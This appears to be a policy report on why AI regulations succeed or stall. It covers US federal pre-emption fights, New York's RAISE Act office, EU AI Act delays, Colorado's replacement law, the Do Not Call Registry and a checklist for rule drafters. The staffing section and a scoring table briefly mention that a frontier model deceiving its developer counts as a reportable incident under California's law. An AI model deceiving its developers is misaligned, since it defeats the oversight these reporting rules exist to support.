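A president can create a duty by executive order, and the next president can cancel it on the first day in office. A statute usually lasts longer because a legislature has to vote to repeal it. An agency with delegated power can change its rules without a new statute, but it has to go through rulemaking again and defend the new rules if someone sues.

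| Basis | Example | Who can end it | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreement | Safety accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 | Any company, for itself | At once |
| Executive order | The 2023 order on reporting | The president | In a day |
| Agency rule | Colorado's rules on automated decisions, drafted in August 2026 | The agency, the legislature or a court | Usually months |
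| Statute | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | The legislature, Congress or a court | Usually years, but 13 days in this case |

The accord came at the end of a month in which Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The 13 days in the last row run from 1 May 2026, when Colorado legislators introduced a bill to replace the state's AI Act, to 14 May, when the governor signed it.

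New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can use its rulemaking power to ask for information after a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DIGIT could therefore require follow-up reports, which California's law does not.

Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives California's incident reports, has express power to make regulations only about equivalent federal schemes. If developers disagree about what "discovering" an incident means, the office can publish its opinion, but California law forbids state agencies to enforce informal guidelines that amount to regulations. Only the legislature or a court could give a binding answer.

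New York's agencies normally have to allow 60 days for comments, so a regulation that DIGIT proposed on 1 January 2027 could not take effect before March. A developer could also ask a court to strike down a regulation that went beyond the statute.

### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify those laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

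The order doesn't cancel any state law, because it is only a president's instruction to officials. Overriding state law, or pre-emption, requires a valid statute from Congress or an agency rule made within powers that Congress granted. The administration therefore has to persuade courts that a state law is already invalid, for example because it interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law. The order cites both grounds, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

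The first target was Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated its right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and argued that the act would force developers to discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

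Three days later a judge approved a pause that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed to. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that xAI doesn't have to request an injunction until 28 days after the attorney general finishes writing rules for the original act or a law that replaces it. So no court had ruled on the act when legislators replaced it.

The pause may also affect the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI's request would be due by 28 January, after the new law had taken effect. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says this leaves the real start date uncertain. Squire Patton Boggs describes the pause as stopping all enforcement, while Jenner & Block describes it as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, so other companies would be wise to prepare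 for 1 January.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. The Justice Department backed the company there too, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. But the judge refused to block the law on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing, and that it had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The decision leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, but it shows that federal support doesn't guarantee a pause.

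Neither case concerned a law on frontier models. A challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would probably focus on compelled speech, since both laws mainly require developers to publish and report information.

The Federal Trade Commission tried a different approach in July 2026, when it voted to seek comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules "impliedly" override a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC's objection is strong against the statement itself, because a policy statement only gives the agency's reading of the law, which courts don't have to adopt.

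Congress does have that authority. A draft House bill in June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

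On 19 November Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a floor, but a federal law that also set a ceiling would override it.

A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. New York's law, for example, could set a shorter deadline than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly. The bill would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of passing a floor there, but the Senate and the president would also have to accept it. Until they do, the state duties remain in force.

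### Hiring the regulator

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the RAISE Act takes effect. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company, became DIGIT's deputy director. The office has to register developers, receive incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, and report annually on the safety of frontier models.

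Attorney General Letitia James, who brings the larger cases, started even later. She announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and named its leader, but the unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes. It will also enforce other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in her office and develop policy proposals.

A small team could manage DIGIT's routine filings. If eight large developers each send four risk summaries a year and each summary takes a reviewer ten working days, the work takes 320 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Incidents are much harder to staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. Investigating an incident like the Hugging Face breach, with more than a thousand long transcripts, could occupy the whole office for months.

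The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, charges banks and insurers for their own supervision, so it has experience with the kind of fees that large developers will pay. Fees protect DIGIT from some budget cuts and let it grow as more developers qualify. But DIGIT needed staff before any developer had registered, so the state had to fund the first hires another way. Relying on so few developers is also a weakness. If eight paid equal shares and one dropped below the revenue threshold, the other seven would each pay 14% more.

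The EU's AI Office had much longer to prepare. In May 2024, 26 months before the office could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, the European Commission announced a plan for more than 140 staff. The office's capacity to supervise those models was smaller than that figure suggests, because only two of the five planned units handled regulation and compliance or safety. The other three mostly promoted research, innovation and useful applications. The 2026 amendment gave the office more to supervise, including most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

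National authorities have most of the remaining work under the AI Act. The 27 member states had to name them by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Some countries divided the work among existing regulators, and Ireland named 15. This lets people who understand medical devices oversee medical AI, but it makes total headcount a poor measure of capacity, because an inspector may spend only one day a week on AI. The act also requires each country to report every two years on its authorities' money and staff and whether they are adequate, which is more useful than a headcount alone.

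California has the required reports sent to Cal OES, an agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Cal OES already runs a 24-hour warning centre, so it can take urgent calls more easily than a new office can. It is less obviously suited to judging whether a model deceived its developer. New York, by contrast, hired a specialist first and still had to build the rest of the operation.

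### Europe's late standards

The AI Act's rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Its requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an engineer can't test for without a more specific document.

Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final act, so the standards bodies began work while the text was still changing.

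The standards missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first deadline would have given companies about 15 months with the standards before the duties were originally due to begin. The first standard, which covers quality management (how a provider organises its work), came out in October 2026, two months after the original start date. The others were still in development.

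In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. It wanted the duties to begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or 12 months after for regulated products, with a latest possible date for each. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and made the latest dates the start dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 16 months later than originally planned, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a year later than planned.

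Lawmakers adopted the amendment only about two months before the first old deadline. (The research service gives the date as 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts Parliament's vote in June.) For half a year, companies had to decide whether to spend money on meeting a deadline that would probably move.

By early December 2026 the act's main duties stood as follows:

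| Duty | Original start | Current start | In effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| General-purpose models released from August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | No |
| Marking by new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Marking by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
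| Bans that the Omnibus added | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| National test programmes for AI companies | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The added bans cover AI uses such as making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

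The transition for content marking has therefore ended, and a provider can no longer rely on having launched its generator before August. The Commission had proposed ending the transition on 2 February 2027, but lawmakers shortened it by two months. A short transition was reasonable because providers could already buy or build marking tools, even if no single tool was good enough.

### Postponements in California and Colorado

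California's AI Transparency Act, which makes large AI generators mark their output, was originally due to start on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, 80 days before that date, Governor Newsom signed an amendment that moved the start to 2 August 2026. The European marking duty started the same day, so companies could prepare for both at once. The EU then gave older systems another four months, so a generator already on sale in both places had to meet California's rule in August and the European one in December.

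Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The governor signed it in May 2024 with a start date of 1 February 2026. A 2025 bill, SB 25B-004, delayed the start to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI compliance company. When a court paused enforcement two months before the new date, the attorney general had not begun to write the rules.

The replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use such a tool, and explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

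National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new law narrower and more practical, while EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Both descriptions are accurate, because the testing requirements were among the hardest to carry out but were also the part most likely to reveal discrimination before it hurt anyone.

This time the rules have a timetable. The Colorado attorney general published a draft on 11 August 2026 and promised a revised one by 23 September, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Comments closed on 26 October at the earliest, and the final rules are due before the 1 January start date. Companies could read a draft 20 weeks before that date but will have fewer than ten weeks with the final text.

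### Whether postponement helps

The case for delay is strongest when the government or a standards body hasn't produced something companies need. If the European duties had begun in August 2026, a provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, build a testing process around the guess, and perhaps rebuild it when the standard appeared. Inspectors would have had no agreed test either. Small companies would have been less able than large ones to afford doing the work twice.

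Critics reply that delay doesn't supply what is missing. Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Colorado's first postponement supports this view, because the rules were still unwritten after five more months and legislators had to replace the whole act. The Denver Gazette reported that when Colorado postponed its law again, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said officials were delaying protection from "real and documented harms".

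Postponing a law also changes what companies expect next time. Suppose preparing on schedule costs a company $400,000, and rushing after the deadline costs $600,000, including any fine. If the company is certain the law will take effect, it should prepare. But if it thinks there is a 40% chance that legislators will repeal the duty first, waiting costs $360,000 on average. Waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of repeal is above one in three. A company that prepared early for Colorado's original act lost much of the money it would have saved by doing nothing.

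The European delay also widens an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their providers later make significant changes to the design. The cut-off moved with the start date, so a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can avoid requirements that would have applied to it under the original timetable. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then change their systems as little as possible.

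On balance, the EU was right to postpone the high-risk duties, because nobody could have been confident of meeting them, but it should have kept the original cut-off for existing systems. The fixed dates are also better than the Commission's idea of having the duties start after the standards were ready. Employees of the companies that the act regulates sit on the committees that write the standards, and they would have had less reason to hurry if finishing them had brought the duties into force.

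The fixed dates could still arrive before the standards do. If the standards are late, the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and following them brings the same presumption of compliance. Companies would need the specifications by about the end of 2026 to have a year with them before December 2027.

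## Which design features predict that a rule can be carried out

Europe's high-risk duties depended on standards that weren't ready, and Colorado's AI Act depended on rules that nobody had started to write. Both problems were visible before the start dates. Research on law and public administration, much of it decades old, suggests what else to check while a rule is still a draft.

### Clear, easy to apply and matched to its purpose

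In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) judges a rule by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have meanings that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

Diver, a law professor, compares three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying. Each has a counterpart in AI.

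| Rule for pilots | Clear? | Easy to apply? | Matched to its purpose? | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Yes | Yes | Poorly, because it grounds many safe pilots | A threshold of 10^26 operations |
| Nobody may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" | No | It looks easy, but involves many smaller judgements | Only if people interpret it as intended | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |
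| Tables combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on | Yes | No | Probably well | An index of several measures of a model |

Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. If healthy pilots may fly after 60, whoever defines "healthy" faces the same choice between a vague standard, such as "reasonably healthy", and a precise one that has little to do with flying, such as how much weight a pilot can lift.

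Clarity and ease of application make the age limit implementable, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

The best balance between clarity and flexibility depends on what the rule is for. According to Diver, clarity matters most when people can easily hide violations or when officials have many cases to decide. Flexibility matters more when a wrong decision would do serious harm. So a law should set a numerical threshold for who must register, since a company can hide a training run, but should leave room for judgement about when to shut a model down.

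*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares settling a law's details in advance with leaving a general standard for courts and agencies to interpret. Settling the details in advance costs more at the start, while a general standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Suppose a detailed definition of an incident costs $2 million to write and $5,000 to apply to each event, while a general one costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The detailed definition is cheaper overall once companies have applied it to more than 40 events. Five developers could reach 40 events within weeks if near misses counted, but might never reach that number if only disasters did.

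That saving disappears if the definition is out of date after 30 events, so lawmakers who settle details early in a fast-moving field also need a quick way to change them.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

A well-worded rule can still fail if many people have to act in turn. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky studied a federal programme in Oakland, California, that needed about 70 agreements. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a review of the book, they mainly blamed the "complexity of joint action", meaning the number of participants whose approval the programme had to win and keep.

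If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is p^n.

| Chance of success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 70 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 49% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.06% |

The results are so low partly because the formula allows only one try at each step. If people can retry a failed step once, each step's chance of success rises from 95% to 99.75%, and all 70 steps succeed 84% of the time. Combining steps also helps. If officials could merge the 70 agreements into 10 and each still had a 95% chance, the programme would succeed 60% of the time. A rule is therefore more likely to be carried out if it has few steps and enough time to repeat the ones that fail.

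An AI label has to get through five steps to reach a viewer. The figures here are invented but plausible for a large generator and a cooperative platform:

| Step | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| The generator marks the video | 95% |
| The mark survives downloading and editing | 60% |
| The platform reads the mark | 90% |
| The platform shows a label | 90% |
| The viewer notices the label | 70% |
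| All five | 32% |

Making the generator perfect would raise the total only to 34%, while raising the mark's chance of survival to 80% would bring it to 43%. Adding a second mark can raise it further. If metadata survives 40% of the time and an invisible watermark independently survives 80% of the time, at least one survives 88% of the time, and the total rises to 47%, provided the platform can read both. This is a good reason for the European code to request two kinds of mark.

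However, real failures are often connected. In Indicator's second audit, everything three of the platforms missed came from Google's and Meta's tools, so repairing one generator could fix thousands of labels.

### Eight features to look for

These ideas suggest eight features that should make a rule easier to carry out.

| Feature | Why it should help |
| --- | --- |
| **Coverage:** companies can tell beforehand that the rule applies to them | They can prepare before the duty begins |
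| **Information:** the duty falls on whoever has the facts | Nobody has to get them from another company first |
| **Means:** the necessary tools, standards and forms exist at the start | Companies don't have to guess what will be acceptable |
| **Trigger:** the duty starts with something people can observe | Two companies with the same facts reach the same answer |
| **Checking:** officials can check compliance cheaply | They can find violations without investigating every company |
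| **Updating:** somebody can change the number or definition | The rule can keep its purpose as technology changes |
| **Recipient:** one authority receives the information, or authorities accept each other's filings | There are fewer steps and less duplication |
| **Lead time:** companies have time, and the regulator has staff, once the details are final | People can correct early mistakes |

### The Do Not Call Registry

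The US National Do Not Call Registry had nearly all of these features when it opened in 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published rules that January to stop most sales calls to any number on a national list. People could add their numbers by phone or online in a few minutes. Telemarketers downloaded the list by area code and removed those numbers from their own lists, so they didn't have to judge whether somebody would mind a call.

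The preparation was unusually good. More than two dozen states already had some kind of list, and the FTC consulted possible contractors and states with their own registries while writing the rules. It hired a contractor a month after publishing them and opened registration on 27 June, less than four months later. Telemarketers could use the list from 2 September, about a month before enforcement began, according to the FTC's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2003 and 2004* (2005).

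People registered more than 10 million numbers in four days and 62 million in a year. The FTC had used the states' experience to plan for about 60 million. Seven states stopped taking registrations for their own lists and relied on the national one, though eight states still hadn't shared their data by late 2004. Industry groups challenged the registry in court and briefly stopped it from operating fully, but an appeals court upheld it.

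Early compliance was high. By the end of 2003, people had registered 55 million numbers and filed about 150,000 complaints, and the FTC found that fewer than 45 companies had received more than 100 complaints each. In a survey of nearly 3,400 adults, 92% of those who had registered reported fewer calls. In another survey, registered people estimated that calls had fallen by 80%. GAO's *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* questioned the 80% figure because it relied on people's memory of calls at least three months earlier, and also doubted that the surveys represented the whole country. The size of the drop is uncertain, but the surveys and the complaints both suggest that calls fell.

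Internet calling, false caller IDs and automatic dialling then made the rule much easier to evade. People who ignored the law could place huge numbers of calls at very little cost. By late 2012 the FTC was receiving roughly 200,000 complaints a month about illegal recorded calls, or robocalls. These complaints peaked in the 2017 financial year.

| Financial year | Numbers registered | Complaints | Complaints per 100 numbers |
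| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 64 million | 0.58 million | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 244 million | 5.0 million | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 254 million | 2.1 million | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 259 million | 2.6 million | 1.0 |

The recent figures come from the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Many people may have stopped bothering to complain, so the figures don't show that people now get as few unwanted calls as in 2004. The number of organisations using the list fell from about 73,000 in 2004 to between 9,000 and 12,500 a year in the early 2020s. Some that stopped using it probably gave up telemarketing, which would mean that callers who ignore the list now make a larger share of the calls.

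The rule was still clear, and an honest company could still follow it, but people who complained often couldn't identify the caller because the caller ID was false. The FTC says it had filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls by January 2026. It also pursued internet phone companies that carried illegal calls, and published daily complaint data to help software block such calls. This shifted part of the work to companies that could still see the calls. Marking rules for AI may need a similar shift as more people run open-weight models on their own computers.

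### How the rules compare

The next table scores 14 rules on the eight features. The first five rules got under way and companies could generally follow them. The next seven stalled or missed much of what they were meant to catch. The last two are too recent to judge.

| Rule | Coverage | Information | Means | Trigger | Checking | Updating | Recipient | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
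| Do Not Call, at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| China's model filings | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| US automated-car crash reports | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| US computer export limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
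| California's incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| India's 2026 labelling rules | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| India's 2024 permission advisory | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU high-risk duties, original dates | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | No |
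| CIRCIA cyber reports | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | No |
| EU marking duty | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
| New York's developer register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part |

These are the main reasons for the scores:

| Rule | Main reason | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do Not Call | Callers only had to compare two lists | High early compliance, then evasion |
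| China's model filings | Applicants can run the published test themselves | 611 completed filings by November 2025 |
| Crash reports | A crash is easy to recognise, but some companies hear of it late | In use since 2021, with three revisions |
| Export limits | Exporters could calculate a computer's speed from its design, but Congress slowed changes | Easy to apply, but auditors called the system ineffective in 2000 |
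| EU compute threshold | Developers can estimate compute before training, but officials struggle to verify it | First information requests in August 2026 |
| Local Law 144 | Officials can't see which employers use the software | Audit results from 18 of 391 employers |
| California's incident reports | Deception and increased risk can take an investigation to establish | Officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify |
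| India's labelling rules | Platforms had ten days to build verification systems | Officials informally delayed strict enforcement |
| India's permission advisory | It gave no test for an "unreliable" model | Replaced within two weeks |
| Colorado's AI Act | The attorney general hadn't started the detailed rules | Replaced before it began |
| EU high-risk duties | The standards were late | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
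| CIRCIA | It overlapped with many other reporting duties, and its details weren't final | The final rule missed its October 2025 deadline |
| EU marking duty | Marking tools exist, but text marks are unreliable | Began in August 2026 |
| New York's register | The form is short, and the portal opened 52 days early | Begins in January 2027 |

An observable trigger best separates the rules that got under way from those that did not. All five that got under way had one, and none of the other seven fully did. The next best feature is having the necessary tools or standards. Five of the seven lacked these completely, but none of the rules that got under way did. Checking clearly failed in four of the seven and in none of the rules that got under way.

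Lead time also separates rules that can be carried out from those that can't, but it overlaps with whether the means to comply exist, because companies can't prepare properly for a standard that hasn't been written. Whether the duty falls on the party with the right information explains little of the difference, since most legislatures chose roughly the right party. Being able to update a rule makes little difference at the start but matters later. Export limits, for example, were easy to apply for years before their numerical threshold became outdated.

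Adding up the scores would hide the main problem with Local Law 144. It has only one "No", but that was enough to undermine the law, because officials couldn't tell which employers had a duty. The same thing happens when chained steps are multiplied, where one factor close to zero makes the product small however high the others are.

Twelve cases support only tentative conclusions. If the five "Yes" scores for triggers had been assigned to the 12 rules at random, they would have matched the successful group about once in 792 tries. With eight features, the chance of a match that good is still only about 1%. Hindsight is a bigger worry than luck, because it is easy to find a definition vague after learning that it failed. Some results could also change, since enforcement of the EU compute threshold has barely begun.

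Diver describes an experiment that would reduce the problem of hindsight. Researchers would give imaginary cases to a random sample of the people a rule covers, then measure how often they agreed with one another, how long they took and how often they reached the answer the rulemaker wanted. Diver warns that these measures would be expensive and imperfect, but an agency could run a small version before the rule takes effect, when nobody yet knows the outcome.

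New York's register and the EU marking duty offer a simpler test of the eight features. Neither has a "No" in any column, so both should get through their first two years without a long postponement. If New York's register stalls in 2027 even though its form is short and its office is ready, the list of features leaves out something important.

### Whether politics explains more

Politics seems to explain several of these failures better than design does. The Commerce Department's reporting proposal had fixable faults but was dropped after a change of president. Colorado's act faced a lawsuit that the federal government joined, and California narrowed its definition of an incident after industry groups objected.

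The EU AI Act allows a fairer comparison because the same lawmakers passed all its duties together. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, while the high-risk duties had to wait for standards. The politics also differed, since the high-risk duties affect many more companies and so had more opponents, but the standards would still have been unfinished with less lobbying.

Diver expects legislatures to prefer vague wording because members who disagree can all vote for a ban on "unreasonable risk", while they would have to settle the argument to agree on a precise number. This is especially likely if a smaller group will fill in the details later. Legislators may therefore have to accept a vague definition to pass the law, and an agency with the power to write binding rules can sometimes make it more precise afterwards.

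Poor design can also give opponents a chance to attack a rule, as Colorado's unwritten rules did. Politics is probably the better explanation when a rule disappears, and design when a surviving rule doesn't work. The Do Not Call Registry, which was popular and ready to use, survived determined opposition from industry.

### Whether simple rules last longer

Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue in *The dog and the frisbee* that bank regulators should answer complexity with a few robust rules, because these work better when regulators can't know the odds of a crisis. Their analogy is a dog that catches a frisbee by keeping its angle of gaze roughly constant as it runs, without solving any equations.

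The statistical reason is that a complicated model may learn accidents of the past instead of lasting patterns. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, express this as:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average, and variance is how much its results change from one sample of data to another. Before noise, a method's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. A simple rule with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 would have an error of 10. A complex rule with a bias of 1 and a variance of 12 would have an error of 13, so it would predict worse despite its lower bias.

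The small number of severe incidents is a serious problem for any index that combines many measures of an AI model, because regulators would have to guess how much weight each measure deserved. In Aikman and colleagues' tests, simple indicators often predicted bank failures in the 2008 crisis better than complex ones. They conclude that simple methods can usefully complement complex ones, not that simple rules should replace them.

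Bank regulation is also evidence against relying on simplicity alone. The 1988 Basel agreement, which set minimum capital for international banks, was 30 pages long, and a supervisor could do its calculations with pen and paper. It sorted loans and other assets into five levels of risk. During the 1990s banks exploited differences in real risk within each level, and critics called the system too blunt. In 1996 regulators let banks use their own models for some risks. In 2004, partly because of how banks had responded to the simple rules, regulators replaced the agreement with one of 347 pages.

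A rule's length is a poor guide to how easy it is to follow. India's permission advisory was short, but it was unclear what "unreliable" meant. China's test for new models has thousands of keywords and questions, but an engineer can run it. Even a simple ban can become complicated in practice. A summary of the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) warns that limits on banks' activities risk being "mired in detail" when regulators implement them.

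Haldane and Madouros make a stronger case for a simple trigger followed by expert judgement. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold in this way. But judgement requires experienced staff, whom a new regulator may not have.

### Whether workable rules are merely weak

The most troubling objection is that companies follow some rules because those rules ask for almost nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. Its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district that made no cuts, but perhaps only because they chose easier music.

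Governments choose their treaties too, so high compliance may only show that they promised what they already meant to do. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger punishment. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation can hold both to a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

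A large developer can easily supply the address and three contacts that New York's register requires, so a full register next year would be weak evidence that a demanding rule could work. Compliance with California's duty to publish a safety framework may be similarly weak evidence, because the law sets no minimum content for the framework.

But a demanding rule can work if officials can check compliance and the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating. The Do Not Call Registry worked even though it took tens of millions of potential customers away from telemarketers. Most manufacturers also met the vinyl chloride limit that they had said would force plants to close. Local Law 144 required much less of employers but still produced very little visible compliance, so a weak rule isn't automatically workable.

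A regulator can estimate a rule's depth (how much it requires companies to change) by measuring what they do before it starts. Rijsbosch and colleagues provided a baseline for the EU's marking duty by finding that only a minority of image generators adequately marked their images in machine-readable form. If a repeat of the study in 2027 finds that most do, the duty has probably changed behaviour, although California's similar rule would also have contributed.

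### A checklist before adoption

Drafters can ask these questions before a legislature votes or an agency publishes its final text. If the answer about the trigger, the means or checking is no, they should fix the rule before setting a start date. The other problems are often easier to fix later.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Repair if the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a company tell beforehand that it is covered? | Five companies classify the same imaginary cases and mostly agree | Use a quantity the company already records, and explain how to count it |
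| Does the duty fall on whoever has the facts? | A diagram of who knows what, and when | Move the duty, or require the other party to share the facts |
| Do the tools, standards and forms exist? | A working form, and a company that has completed it | Start the duty a fixed time after publishing them, with a final date for a fallback |
| Can staff observe the trigger? | An engineer recognises it in a sample log without a lawyer's help | Replace judgements about risk or intent with a list of events |
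| Can an official check compliance cheaply? | A trial inspection, with its cost and error rate | Require a short declaration, including any claimed exemption, and check a random sample |
| Can somebody update the number or definition? | A named body, a review date and a stated reason for changes | Delegate a narrow power that applies only to future cases |
| Does one filing satisfy every authority that needs it? | A list of existing duties that ask for the same facts | Accept equivalent filings, or forward them automatically |
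| Is there enough time and staff after the details are final? | A timetable with room for a failed first attempt, and names in the key jobs | Delay enforcement for the affected duty only |
| Would the rule change what companies do? | A survey of current practice before the start | Ask for more, and raise the penalty and the amount of checking to match |
| Will the legal authority outlast the next election? | The statute that supports each duty | Seek a statute before companies build systems around the rule |
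| What will the easiest evasion look like? | An attempt by outside experts to avoid the rule legally and illegally | Add a duty for another party that can still see the activity |
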